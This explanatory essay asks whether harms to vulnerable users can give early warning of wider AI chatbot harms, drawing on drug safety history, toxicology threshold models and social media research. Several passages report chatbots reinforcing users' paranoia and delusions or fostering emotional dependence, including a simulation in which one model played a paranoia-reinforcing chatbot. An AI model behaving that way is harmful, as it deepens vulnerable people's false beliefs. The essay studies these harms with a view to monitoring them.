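# Using the most vulnerable users as early warning signals for AI harms

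## What it means to treat vulnerable users as a warning signal

Some products harm certain people at levels of use that don't hurt most others. Doctors and public health agencies watch these people closely, both to protect them and because their injuries are sometimes the first visible sign of a danger to many others. Reports of delusions, emotional dependence and suicide among users of AI chatbots have prompted psychiatrists and others to propose monitoring AI products in a similar way after release.

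Early warning signals are needed because tests before release miss some harms. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) reports that drug studies generally enrol no more than 3,000 people and tend to leave out the young, the old and people with several illnesses at once. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 has about a 74 per cent chance of including no injured patient. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, so a harm affecting one user in 10,000 would have reached 70,000 people.

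Chatbot developers also often test their systems on artificial users. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that short simulated conversations may be a poor guide to real ones, which sometimes run for days while the chatbot adapts to what the user has told it. The paper's own experiment has the same limit. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with varying degrees of paranoia, and another played the chatbot in one of six styles, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Over 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side raised paranoia on the other. This is decent evidence of how the model responds to a paranoid user, but much weaker evidence of what a person would come to believe after two weeks of talking to a chatbot.

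Post-deployment monitoring means watching how a product affects people after its release. The established form for medicines is pharmacovigilance, which involves detecting and assessing harmful effects of drugs already in use. Its practitioners look for a signal, which is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm, strong enough to justify investigation but not proof. Sentinel surveillance means closely monitoring selected sites or groups to learn early about a wider population. Its benefit is lead time, the time between the first usable signal in one group and the recognition of the harm by other means.

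Whether a person is harmed depends on their exposure, meaning how much, how long and in what way they use the product, and on their susceptibility, meaning how readily they come to harm at a given level of exposure. A vulnerable user is someone with raised susceptibility, which can last for decades, as in some psychotic illnesses, or for a week of grief or bad sleep, so no list of diagnoses would cover everyone at risk. Susceptibility and exposure tend to go together. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis are liable to form overconfident beliefs on little evidence, and that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often lonely, which predisposes them to longer and more frequent chatbot use. A high count of injuries in such a group could therefore come from either greater susceptibility or greater exposure.

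To call vulnerable users a warning signal is to run together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that vulnerable users suffer *more* harm is about rates. Testing it requires knowing how many injuries occurred, among how many people or conversations, and how often the same people would have had the same trouble without the product (the base rate). The base rate is especially important in psychiatry because people with psychotic illnesses also have delusions without using AI.

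The claim that vulnerable users suffer harm *earlier* is about when harm begins. A group could have ten times as many injuries as everyone else and still give no lead time if the injuries began in the same month for both.

The claim that harm to vulnerable users *forecasts* harm to others is the hardest to establish, because it requires following those others afterwards and having some reason to expect the same mechanism to affect them. For example, peanuts can kill a person with an allergy within minutes, which is a reason to label food, but that reaction doesn't predict harm to people without the allergy.

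### AIDS and the blood supply

Haemophilia is an inherited lack of a protein that blood needs to clot. In the 1970s a concentrate of the missing protein, factor VIII, transformed treatment, and patients' life expectancy reached 60 by 1980. Manufacturers made the concentrate from pooled plasma. Each pool came from 1,000 to 20,000 or more donors, according to *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), the Institute of Medicine's official inquiry into the spread of HIV through blood products.

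In early 1982 a doctor telephoned Bruce Evatt at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US agency that investigates new diseases. A haemophilia patient had died of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, an infection of people with failing immune systems. *The tragic history of AIDS in the hemophilia population, 1982–1984* (Evatt, 2006) describes the search for earlier cases. CDC handled requests for pentamidine, a drug used against the infection, and found no earlier request for a haemophilia patient in its files. A search of the journals found one case, from a decade earlier, in a patient who had received high doses of a hormone. The infection had therefore been almost unknown in people with haemophilia. By July there were three cases among roughly 20,000 Americans with haemophilia A, and CDC considered that enough to publish.

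The three cases were informative because the patients were heterosexual men with haemophilia. Most people then known to have the new syndrome were gay men, and leading scientists suspected causes such as inhaled amyl nitrites or antibodies to sperm, neither of which could explain these cases. Evatt compared the affected groups, which by then also included injecting drug users and Haitian immigrants, and found little in common among them except a high risk of blood-borne infection. No two of the three patients were known to have received concentrate from the same lot, which made a single bad batch a less likely cause. On 16 July 1982, CDC's *Pneumocystis carinii Pneumonia among Persons with Hemophilia A* raised the possibility that blood products were transmitting an infectious agent.

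Their treatment exposed these men to a very large number of donors, whether or not haemophilia itself made them easier to infect. Suppose one donor in 10,000 carried the agent. A patient transfused with blood from 16 donors would have a 0.16 per cent chance of receiving some from a carrier, while a pool of 20,000 donors would include at least one carrier 86 per cent of the time. People with severe haemophilia injected concentrate made from such pools frequently for years. Their illness could forecast illness in other recipients because they drew on the same donor population, only far more heavily.

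Confirmation came 21 weeks later, on 10 December 1982, when CDC's *Possible Transfusion-Associated Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* described an infant without haemophilia who had fallen ill after transfusions from 19 donors, one of whom had since developed AIDS. The infant had received that donor's platelets in March 1981, sixteen months before CDC published the haemophilia cases, so the danger had already reached people outside the group. The haemophilia cases clearly led to earlier recognition of the danger, but it is less clear that haemophilia patients were infected first.

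Officials and industry made poor use of the lead time. At a public meeting in Atlanta on 4 January 1983, CDC staff argued for excluding high-risk donors and testing donated blood for a hepatitis B marker common among AIDS patients. By Evatt's account, blood bank representatives answered that a rare disorder in eight haemophilia patients and one transfusion recipient did not justify changing policy. Evatt was a party to the dispute, and the sceptics had some reason for caution. Nobody had found an agent, and patients feared a return to the crippling bleeds of the years before concentrate. CDC had also raised a false alarm in 1976, when, as the Institute of Medicine recounts, it urged mass vaccination against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some people died of complications attributed to the vaccine.

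The inquiry nonetheless judged that it would have been reasonable to require both screening measures in January 1983, and that adopting either one earlier would probably have reduced infections. In June 1983, the main blood banking organisations still estimated the risk at about one case per million patients transfused. A licensed blood test became available in March 1985, 32 months after the first haemophilia report. The virus eventually infected more than half of the country's 16,000 people with haemophilia and over 12,000 transfusion recipients. Faster action could not have prevented all of these infections, because the virus was circulating in Los Angeles by 1979 and caused no symptoms for years in most people who carried it.

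### The cost to the people named

*Addressing Future Epidemics*, in its history of AIDS discrimination, records that researchers spoke informally of a "4H club" of homosexual men, haemophiliacs, heroin users and Haitians. In March 1983, the Public Health Service asked members of the risk groups not to give blood. It acknowledged in the same recommendations, which the Hemophilia Federation of America reproduces, that each group contained many people who probably had little risk.

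Haitians fared especially badly because their label named a nationality, not a way of catching the disease. *Reflections on 30 Years of AIDS* (De Cock, Jaffe and Curran, 2011) calls the designation useful for public health but says it led to discrimination against Haitian Americans. CDC's May 1985 update, *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*, stopped listing Haitian-born patients separately, citing evidence that heterosexual contact and contaminated needles played a role in transmission, but it kept "Haitian entrants to the United States" among those who should not donate. Tens of thousands of people were still marching against the stigma in 1990.

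Fear of stigma also slowed the response to the signal. At a meeting in July 1982, participants objected that excluding gay donors would stigmatise them without proof, and haemophilia groups feared being associated with a disease of gay men. Some blood banks refused to share donor lists with CDC investigators, partly because they feared embarrassing donors. Schools later barred children who had the virus.

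In HemAware's *Bleeding disorders research*, CDC epidemiologist J. Michael Soucie recalled that people with haemophilia had made a demand. If officials were going to treat them as "the canaries in the coal mine for blood safety", they wanted surveillance that would catch the next contaminant before thousands fell ill. From 1998 CDC ran this kind of sentinel surveillance through specialist treatment centres, testing patients' blood for HIV and hepatitis. *Evaluation of CDC's Hemophilia Surveillance Program* reports that the system covered about 18,800 people with haemophilia by 2011. Participants or their parents gave consent, and only the treatment centres could link a record to a name.

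### Thalidomide

The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in October 1957, and doctors there and elsewhere came to prescribe it for morning sickness. Most estimates of the number of children it harmed exceed 10,000. Many had missing or shortened limbs, and others had malformed ears, eyes or hearts. Embryos are susceptible to this damage for only a few weeks early in pregnancy, when even a small exposure can cause it.

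In December 1961, the Australian obstetrician William McBride reported in a letter to *The Lancet* that almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had severe abnormalities, compared with about 1.5 per cent of babies in general. The German manufacturer had withdrawn the drug a few weeks earlier, after a warning from the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz.

Thalidomide also injured adult users, and doctors reported that injury sooner. On 31 December 1960, almost eleven months before the German withdrawal, the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from Leslie Florence, a general practitioner, describing numbness and tingling in the hands and feet of four patients who had taken the drug for many months. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the Food and Drug Administration in Washington, noticed the letter and asked the US applicant for more evidence, including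 evidence of safety in pregnancy. The drug did not reach the American market in those years.

So the order of events was nearly the reverse of what the canary image suggests. Unborn children suffered far more harm, and the first known case dates from December 1956, before the drug was on sale. Yet the first published reports of harm concerned adults with ordinary susceptibility and long exposure. The malformations also did not predict similar harm in other users. The nerve damage in adults was a different injury, caused by a different pattern of use. The harm to children was still ample reason to withdraw the drug.

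### Proposals to monitor AI as medicines are monitored

The harm caused by thalidomide did much to create modern pharmacovigilance, and the idea of extending pharmacovigilance to software is recent. Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for monitoring the harmful effects of algorithms in healthcare. In 2024, Balendran and colleagues developed the proposal around five practices: evaluating algorithms after approval, filing case reports, using standard data formats, assessing causes, and publishing known adverse effects by patient group.

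To judge whether a drug caused a reaction, doctors may stop the drug and see whether the reaction fades, or give it again and see whether the reaction returns. Balendran and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI systems, in which engineers try to reproduce an error and then remove components one at a time to find the cause. This suits a program that misreads a scan. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because an engineer can reproduce the reply but not the harm to the person who read it, which may have developed over weeks.

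General-purpose chatbots also fall outside the rules for medical software, because their makers do not market them as medical products. Psychiatric Times (2025) called the evidence in its survey of chatbot harms "necessarily anecdotal", because nobody had monitored such harms systematically. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, proposed that governments require vendors to report safety problems, perhaps by adapting existing product-safety schemes.

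Psychiatrists would also need agreed terms for what they were reporting. The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* defines such an event as an unintended negative outcome, whether cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychopathological, that is "temporally associated" with the use of a digital system. The definition deliberately leaves causation open, because the preprint argues that the label "AI-induced psychosis" claims more than the evidence supports and excludes problems such as emotional dependence and social withdrawal. It calls the monitoring of these events "digital psychopathovigilance" and proposes classifying each one by the kind of experience, the presumed mechanism, the severity, the features of the system and the vulnerability of the user. These records would show which of the people already harmed were vulnerable. Showing that vulnerable users suffer more harm would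 also require the total number of vulnerable and other users, and using that harm as a forecast would require dates and follow-up of other users.

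## Working out which harms appear first in susceptible people

Toxicologists use a simple model to explain why a chemical makes some people ill before others. *Distributions of Individual Susceptibility among Humans for Toxic Effects* (Hattis, Banati and Goble, 1999) describes the model's central assumption that each person's body can absorb a certain amount of stress, and illness begins when exposure exceeds that threshold. The number of people who fall ill at a given exposure is therefore the number whose thresholds lie below it.

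The same reasoning can apply to a chatbot if exposure means, for example, the hours a week someone spends discussing a frightening idea with it. A vulnerable user is then someone with a low threshold for harm.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, all with the same exposure. Of these, 20,000 (2 per cent) are vulnerable and have a mean threshold of 2, while the other 980,000 have a mean threshold of 4. Thresholds in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which means about two-thirds of people are within 1 of their group's mean.

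An exposure of 1 harms the 15.9 per cent of vulnerable users whose thresholds are at least one standard deviation below their group's mean. Among other users, it harms only the 0.135 per cent whose thresholds are at least three standard deviations below their own group's mean.

| Exposure | Vulnerable users harmed | Other users harmed | Vulnerable share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,170 | 1,320 | 71% |
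| 1.5 | 6,170 | 6,090 | 50% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 22,300 | 31% |
| 3 | 16,800 | 155,500 | 10% |

The other users outnumber the vulnerable by 49 to 1, so they account for most of the cases when a vulnerable person's risk is less than 49 times theirs. At exposure 1, a vulnerable person's risk is 118 times as high, because only the tail of the larger group's curve lies below 1. The ratio falls to 22 at exposure 2 and about five at exposure 3. Vulnerable users remain at higher risk throughout, even when nine out of ten injured people come from the other group.

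Running totals are slow to show when most new cases start coming from users who are not vulnerable. This happens at an exposure of about 1.05, but vulnerable users still make up most of the total until exposure reaches 1.5. As exposure rises from 1 to 2, about 27,800 more people are harmed, and three-quarters of them are not vulnerable. Sorting cases by date and examining the latest ones separately would show the shift sooner.

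The example assumes that vulnerable users suffer more harm. Whether they suffer it earlier depends on how exposure changes. The vulnerable group reaches any given rate of harm two units of exposure before the others do, so if everyone's exposure grew by one unit a year, the gap would be two years. If the company released the product at exposure 3, both groups would start being harmed on the same day and there would be no lead time. An update that suddenly made each hour of use more dangerous would have much the same effect. Harm to the vulnerable group forecasts harm to the others only because the example gives the others thresholds that their exposure can reach.

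If the vulnerable group made up 0.1 per cent of users instead of 2 per cent, it would account for only 11 per cent of the cases at exposure 1, and complaints pooled from all users would give little hint that it was more susceptible. Monitoring the group separately would still reveal the difference. About 16 of 100 vulnerable users would be harmed at exposure 1, while there is an 87 per cent chance that none of 100 other users would be.

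Real thresholds probably don't follow a plain bell curve. Hattis and colleagues compared 2,700 measurements of how people's bodies handle chemicals with a bell curve and a log-normal curve, and the log-normal curve fitted much better. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the threshold follows a bell curve, as one would expect when many factors each multiply a person's risk. The worked example still works if each unit of exposure stands for a doubling of use. But the data seemed to contain more people at the high-risk end than even the log-normal curve would predict. Data on body chemistry can't establish whether psychological thresholds behave similarly, but if they do, there will be more early cases than either curve predicts.

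How much thresholds vary from person to person also affects how much warning there is. Hattis and colleagues take a dose that harms 5 per cent of people and cut it to a tenth. The lower dose still harms 1.4 people in a thousand if thresholds vary a great deal, but fewer than one in a million if they vary little. As exposure rises, a harm with widely varying thresholds therefore produces scattered cases over a wide range of exposures before it becomes common, while a harm with similar thresholds becomes common with hardly any warning.

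### Many people at small risk

The reversal in the table is an example of an argument the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). He pointed out that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. In his figures for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest chance of having a baby with the syndrome, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had so many babies overall that they accounted for 51 per cent of cases. Mothers aged 40 and over, whose chance was at least 13 per 1,000, accounted for 13 per cent.

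Rose also gave results from a British study of heart disease. The men at greatest risk, who had both the usual risk factors and signs of a poor blood supply to the heart, made up 2 per cent of the participants and suffered 12 per cent of the heart attacks over five years. Yet 78 per cent of them had no heart attack in that time. Belonging to a vulnerable group is therefore a weak guide to what will happen to a particular person, even where it predicts the group's overall risk well.

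Rose distinguished two questions that doctors tend to merge: why one person falls ill and another does not, and why a population has many cases or few. Blood pressure varied about as much, proportionally, among Kenyan nomads as among London civil servants, perhaps for the same largely genetic reasons. But high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads, and comparing Londoners with one another would not have explained why.

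Rose's argument was about prevention, but it both supports and limits the use of vulnerable users as an early warning signal. Their injuries can reveal a danger while it is still small. But a company that saw 71 per cent of its early cases in one group could easily conclude that the problem lay with that group and not with its product. If it then protected all 20,000 vulnerable users perfectly and let exposure rise to 2, it would prevent 10,000 injuries, but 22,300 other people would still come to harm. Rose accepted that protecting high-risk people was often necessary, but thought it a stopgap until somebody found and removed the cause of the high rate.

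### Why extremes react strongly to small changes

Severe cases can also be informative when no separate vulnerable group exists. If a whole population's scores on some measure of distress follow one bell curve, and a new product raises everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations, few people would notice the change in themselves. But the share of people more than three standard deviations above the old average, who might need hospital care, would nearly double, from 0.135 to 0.26 per cent. The share more than one standard deviation above it, who are merely having a hard time, would rise by a third, from 15.9 to 21.2 per cent.

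In absolute numbers, milder cases increase more than severe ones. Per million people, the shift adds about 53,000 people above the milder mark and 1,200 severe cases. The milder increase is also easier to detect in a survey. Among 10,000 people, severe cases would go from about 14 to 26, a rise a little over three times the usual chance variation, while milder ones would go from about 1,590 to 2,120, almost fifteen times the chance variation. But families, hospitals and courts notice severe cases without a survey. A company that could measure ordinary distress among all its users would have less need to wait for emergencies.

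*The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (Rose and Day, 1990) gives evidence that populations do shift as a whole. It used existing data on adults from 52 populations in 32 countries to compare each population's average with its share of extreme cases. The correlation (where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship) was 0.97 between average alcohol consumption and the share of heavy drinkers. It was 0.94 for body mass index and obesity, 0.85 for blood pressure and hypertension, and 0.78 for average salt intake and very high intake.

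Some of this is arithmetic, because the heavy drinkers' own consumption helps raise the average. The comparison is also between places, whereas a warning system has to detect changes in one place over time. Two studies of psychiatric symptoms come closer to that. Anderson, Huppert and Rose (1993), in *Normality, deviance and minor psychiatric morbidity in the community*, analysed questionnaires from 6,317 people in Britain and found that subgroups with higher average symptom scores also had more people above the threshold for a probable disorder. Whittington and Huppert (1996), in *Changes in the prevalence of psychiatric disorder in a community*, used a seven-year follow-up and found that a one-point fall in the average score was associated with a 6 per cent fall in the prevalence of disorder.

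Body weight is a counterexample to the idea that a whole population shifts together. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women* analysed surveys from 37 low- and middle-income countries and found that heavy women's weight had risen considerably while thin women's had hardly changed. Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, doubt for related reasons that shifting the whole population is the best way to prevent adult obesity. A rise in severe distress among chatbot users could likewise come from a small shift in everybody or a large one in a few people. Counting severe cases can't distinguish the two without also measuring distress among users in the middle of the distribution.

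### Harms that never reach most people

Pharmacologists have long known that some people would never have certain drug reactions, whatever the dose. The threshold model does not fit these reactions because it assumes that everyone would come to harm at some level of exposure. *Adverse drug reactions* (Coleman and Pontefract, 2016) describes the traditional division between type A and type B reactions. Type A reactions depend on the dose and follow from the drug's known action, as when a drug that prevents clotting causes bleeding. Type B reactions are idiosyncratic, meaning peculiar to certain people, and cannot be predicted from the drug's normal action.

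Dose matters in type B reactions that are immune, according to *Susceptibility to adverse drug reactions* (Ferner and Aronson, 2019), which calls the opposite view a misconception. The paper cites a soldier who reacted to an injection of 15,000 units of penicillin and later had a milder, shorter reaction to 100 units. It considers the important distinction to be between reactions that would affect every patient, though at different doses, and reactions that affect only some patients "however large a dose is administered". In the worked example, the second kind of harm has a dose-response curve for the 20,000 and none for the 980,000.

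Two of the genetic susceptibilities that Ferner and Aronson describe show why this matters for forecasting. One affects how people respond to succinylcholine, a muscle relaxant that most people's blood breaks down quickly. In people with a faulty version of the enzyme that breaks it down, the drug can paralyse the breathing muscles for much longer. Higher doses prolong the paralysis in both groups, but a far smaller dose paralyses susceptible people for the same length of time. A long paralysis in one of these patients therefore indicates fairly well what a much larger dose would do to anybody.

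Abacavir, an HIV drug, can cause serious skin reactions, which are much more common in people with one variant of an immune-system gene. In these people, the drug alters a protein so that the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. Their reactions give doctors an excellent reason to test for the variant before prescribing, but doctors can't predict much from them about what more abacavir would do to a patient without the variant.

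Early in a product's life, the two kinds of harm can be hard to tell apart. If researchers followed 1,000 users who were not vulnerable at exposure 1 in the worked example, they would have a 26 per cent chance of seeing no injuries, and might then wrongly conclude that the harm was confined to vulnerable people. At exposure 3, the same 1,000 users would suffer about 159 injuries. Researchers can therefore best test whether vulnerable users' injuries forecast injuries among other users by following the few people without known vulnerabilities whose exposure is already far above everyone else's. If these people stay well, the forecast is probably wrong.

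Age can change the kind of injury as well as its likelihood. Ferner and Aronson report that metoclopramide, a drug that blocks the brain chemical dopamine, was more than thirty times as likely to cause sudden involuntary movements in people under 20 as in people over 65. The older group was more likely to develop the stiffness and slowness of parkinsonism. Neither group's typical injury would have predicted the other's. Similarly, someone who monitors a chatbot's effects only on teenagers may miss a different danger to people in their seventies.

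Drug reactions give some reason to think that harms can be forecast. According to *Immune mechanisms of idiosyncratic drug-induced liver injury*, idiosyncratic reactions make up only about 10 per cent of adverse drug reactions. *Adverse Drug Reaction Trajectories in Older Adults*, a 2026 review, reports that type A reactions predominate in old people, whose frailty amplifies effects that doctors already expect from the drug. But idiosyncratic reactions generally affect fewer than 1 per cent of patients, so they are likely to be among the surprises after a drug's release. There is also no particular reason to expect chatbot harms to divide in the same proportions.

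Dohnány and colleagues' view of delusions resembles type A. They think the basic process, in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs, applies broadly but poses a greater risk to people with mental health conditions. If they are right, severe delusions in a few users should be accompanied by milder overconfidence in many. But heavy use might also make most people slightly more sure of themselves without ever bringing them close to delusion. Their simulations cannot show which is true because they had no human participants.

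### Harms that reach the heaviest users first

The worked example gave everyone the same exposure. In practice exposure varies enormously, and this can produce exactly the same counts with no vulnerable group. Suppose all 1,000,000 users have the ordinary mean threshold of 4, but 20,000 of them work with the product all day and have two more units of exposure than the rest. When most users are at exposure 1, these 20,000 are at exposure 3, and the injuries match the first row of the table, with 3,170 among the 20,000 and 1,320 among everyone else.

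Loss of skill among professionals is a harm that would not appear first in psychiatrically vulnerable people. A radiologist who reads every scan with an AI system's suggestions gets little practice at reading scans alone, and might slowly get worse at it. The people most at risk would be competent, employed and healthy, and would have used the system every working day for years, so psychiatric clinics and crisis lines would not see them. The radiologist might not notice either, because the loss would show only when the system was unavailable or wrong. To detect it, a hospital would have to test its staff without the system, ideally both before they started using it and afterwards.

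Coleman and Pontefract note that the traditional division of adverse drug reactions into two types fails for injuries that build up over a long period, such as weakened bones after prolonged use of corticosteroids, and for reactions to stopping a drug. They prefer to describe each reaction by its dose, its time course and the patient's susceptibility. Ferner and Aronson give the example of anthracyclines, whose delayed damage to the heart becomes more likely as the patient's total dose rises. When harm accumulates like this, the first people to suffer it may simply be those who started earliest and used the product most.

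Harm to heavy users can be a good forecast of harm to other people, provided that other people's use is heading toward the same level. Haemophilia patients gave early warning of contaminated blood largely because they had received plasma from so many donors. The condition of today's most intensive AI users is useful for predicting how office workers will fare if most of them will soon use AI as much. If most people will never use it that much, the injuries to heavy users are still real but don't predict what will happen to everyone else.

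### Harms that no individual notices

Other harms are so small for each person that neither the vulnerable nor the heavily exposed would stand out. Suppose that 10 per cent of adults sleep badly in any month, and that a product raises this to 10.5 per cent among its 1,000,000 users, or 5,000 more people. A doctor with 200 patients who use it would expect to see 21 bad sleepers instead of 20, but the number would vary by about four from chance alone. None of those patients could tell whether the product had caused their bad sleep.

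Medicine's reporting schemes have failed on harms like this. Coleman and Pontefract write that voluntary reports work best when an event is rare, affecting fewer than 1 per cent of patients, and looks like something a drug would cause. Such reports are much worse at detecting a small increase in common events such as heart attacks and strokes. Coleman and Pontefract say this is why it took so long to discover that the painkiller rofecoxib damaged the heart, even though a great many people were taking it. Doctors saw the heart attacks but had no reason to connect them with a painkiller, because the patients were at an age when heart attacks are common anyway.

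Rose explained why better studies of individuals may not help. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking would not differ between the two groups. Rose's real example was Scotland, where the water is soft everywhere and researchers could find no connection between soft water and deaths from heart disease. The connection was plain across the United Kingdom as a whole, where water hardness varies much more, although this did not prove that soft water was the cause.

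The same difficulty would arise if nearly everyone used similar chatbots. A study comparing users who became dependent on them with users who did not would find loneliness, anxiety or youth, because those would still differ between the groups. The study could be accurate and still give the impression that the chatbots played no part. Some possible harms would not even produce individual cases to compare, for example if writing assistants made everyone's prose and opinions a little more alike. The evidence would have to come from comparing places or periods with very different levels of use.

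### A checklist for telling the harms apart

The following observations narrow down which kind of harm a product is causing, though none is conclusive on its own. Most of them require information about people who are well.

- Compare vulnerable and other users who have the same exposure. If the vulnerable still suffer more, susceptibility is at work. If the difference disappears, the group was only using the product more, and the people to watch are the heaviest users of every kind.
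- Look for injuries among the heaviest users who have no known vulnerability. A rate that climbs with their exposure suggests a harm that could reach everyone. A rate that stays at the base rate, in a group large enough to have shown a rise, suggests an idiosyncratic one.
- Ask ordinary users about mild forms of the same trouble. If vulnerable users are developing delusions and the average user is becoming slightly more certain of doubtful ideas, the two may share a mechanism. If the average user has not changed at all, the severe cases are weaker evidence of a general danger.
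- Check that the injury is the same in each group, as it was not with thalidomide.
- Follow the vulnerable share of new cases as use grows. A falling share is what the threshold model predicts when a harm is spreading to everyone else. It can also fall because vulnerable people have stopped using the product, or because journalists have begun to look for other kinds of victim.
- Find out what happens when people stop, as doctors do with a suspect drug. Trouble that appears only when the product is taken away suggests dependence or a lost skill, and calls for testing people without it.
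- Where no cluster of cases exists, compare common outcomes such as sleep, exam results or sick leave before and after the product arrived, and between places that adopted it early and late. A small change across a whole population is invisible in reports about individuals, however vulnerable they are.

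## Checking the pattern against social media

Chatbots have had a mass audience only since late 2022. Teenagers have used social media for about twenty years, and company researchers, psychologists and courts have all examined what happened to them. That record is long enough to test separately whether vulnerable users suffer more harm, whether they suffer it earlier, and whether harm to them predicts harm to other people.

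### Body image on Instagram

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), disclosed thousands of internal documents. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic For Teen Girls, Its Research Shows* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported that the company had publicly played down what its researchers had learned about Instagram and teenagers' mental health.

Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue openly against social media in *Social media is harming adolescents*, but the main figures they collect are Meta's own. In a six-country study, one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22 per cent said it improved their body image. In a separate survey of 50,590 users in ten countries, 37 per cent of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26 per cent of all users.

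The company replied that the one-in-three figure was a share only of girls who already had body image problems. If so, it describes a vulnerable group and provides no comparison with other girls. Facebook also published some of the slides, with notes warning that they recorded participants' subjective perceptions and could not establish cause. The warning served the company's interests, but it was correct, because girls who report how they feel after using Instagram can't know how they would have felt without it.

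Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters report from October 2025, describes a later study by Meta's researchers. During the 2023–2024 school year, they asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then manually reviewed a sample of the posts each had seen over three months. Posts that focused on bodies, judged body types or concerned disordered eating made up 10.5 per cent of the posts seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3 per cent of those seen by the others.

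Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the posts made teenagers feel bad, because teenagers who already felt bad might have been looking for such posts. The researchers sorted teenagers by whether they reported harm, so the study also can't show how much more often vulnerable teenagers come to harm. It is much better evidence about exposure, which was about three times as high in the group that felt bad.

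Instagram may have supplied some of that exposure. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that Instagram recommended accounts full of images of underweight women to users who had shown an interest in getting thin. If the people who react badly to such images also look at them longest, a recommendation system can show them more, whereas a medicine doesn't raise its own dose in patients who react badly to it. In the threshold model, such users would have a low threshold and rising exposure.

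The other teenagers saw body-focused posts too. If both groups looked at equal numbers of posts, the 926 who did not often feel bad would have seen 57 per cent of all the body-focused posts in the study. Meta would also have struggled to track any of this routinely, because its existing screening tools, built to catch rule violations, missed 98.5 per cent of the sensitive content that the researchers thought might be unsuitable for teenagers.

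### Who is affected, and for how long

Psychologists in Amsterdam have tried to measure teenagers' susceptibility to social media directly. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) questioned teenagers six times a day for a week and estimated a separate effect for each one. After passive use, such as scrolling through other people's posts, 46 per cent felt better, 44 per cent felt no different and 10 per cent felt worse.

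If those 10 per cent were the same people every month, a company could find them once and keep watching them. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, tested this by following 297 Dutch teenagers for two three-week periods, six months apart. A teenager's general happiness in the first period predicted happiness in the second well, with a correlation of 0.73. The effect of social media on a teenager's happiness was much less stable, with a correlation of only 0.11 between the two periods, and the effect on self-esteem had a correlation of 0.25.

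Social media use had a negative effect on happiness in both periods for only 3 per cent of the teenagers. The averages and spreads that Pouwels and colleagues report imply, assuming a bell curve, that roughly 28 per cent were negatively affected in the first period and 12 per cent in the second, so about 3 per cent would be in both groups by chance. For self-esteem, it had a negative effect both times for 9 per cent, against about 6 per cent expected by chance, so there may be a small group with a lasting susceptibility.

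The study probably overstates how much people change, because the Netherlands went through its first COVID-19 lockdown between the two periods, the researchers asked about time online differently the second time, and an effect estimated from several dozen short surveys is imprecise. Still, the gap between 0.73 and 0.11 is large. Teenagers who were unhappy in November were likely to be unhappy in June, but those whom social media had upset in November were not much more likely than others to be upset by it in June.

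Estimates of the size of the affected group have also varied. In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), 479 Dutch teenagers kept a daily diary for 100 days in early 2023. Of these, 64 per cent tended to be less happy on days when they used social media more, compared with 28 per cent in an earlier three-week study from the same research group. The choice of apps may partly explain the difference. The earlier research covered Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp, while the diaries also covered TikTok and YouTube, which had two of the worst average effects. WhatsApp had no average effect on happiness, and Snapchat had a slightly positive one.

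Teenagers with negative effects did not reliably differ from the rest in age, gender or how clearly they saw themselves. The effects were small, accounting on average for less than 1 per cent of the day-to-day variation in happiness. The teenagers reported their mood and social media use on the same evening, so some of the association could come from them scrolling more on bad days.

Age does seem to matter over longer periods. In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) analysed yearly surveys of 17,409 people in Britain aged 10 to 21. When girls aged 11 to 13 used social media more than was usual for them, they tended to be less satisfied with their lives a year later. The same was true of boys aged 14 and 15, and of both sexes at 19. Orben and colleagues estimated the link separately for 22 combinations of age and sex, and seven of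 the estimates were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. All seven were small, with a rise of one standard deviation in use predicting a fall of 0.07 to 0.13 standard deviations in satisfaction.

These windows are evidence that people suffer more harm at certain ages, but they provide no lead time for a warning. If a 12-year-old girl is more susceptible than her 16-year-old sister and both start using an app on the same day, it will still begin to affect them at the same time.

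Randomised experiments avoid the problem of unhappy people choosing to use social media more. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. The researchers paid about a quarter of the users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and the rest to deactivate theirs for only one week. Deactivating Instagram for six weeks rather than one improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group of users. But people who were already in a poor emotional state did not benefit significantly more than others, although they did in a smaller experiment that two of the same researchers published in 2020.

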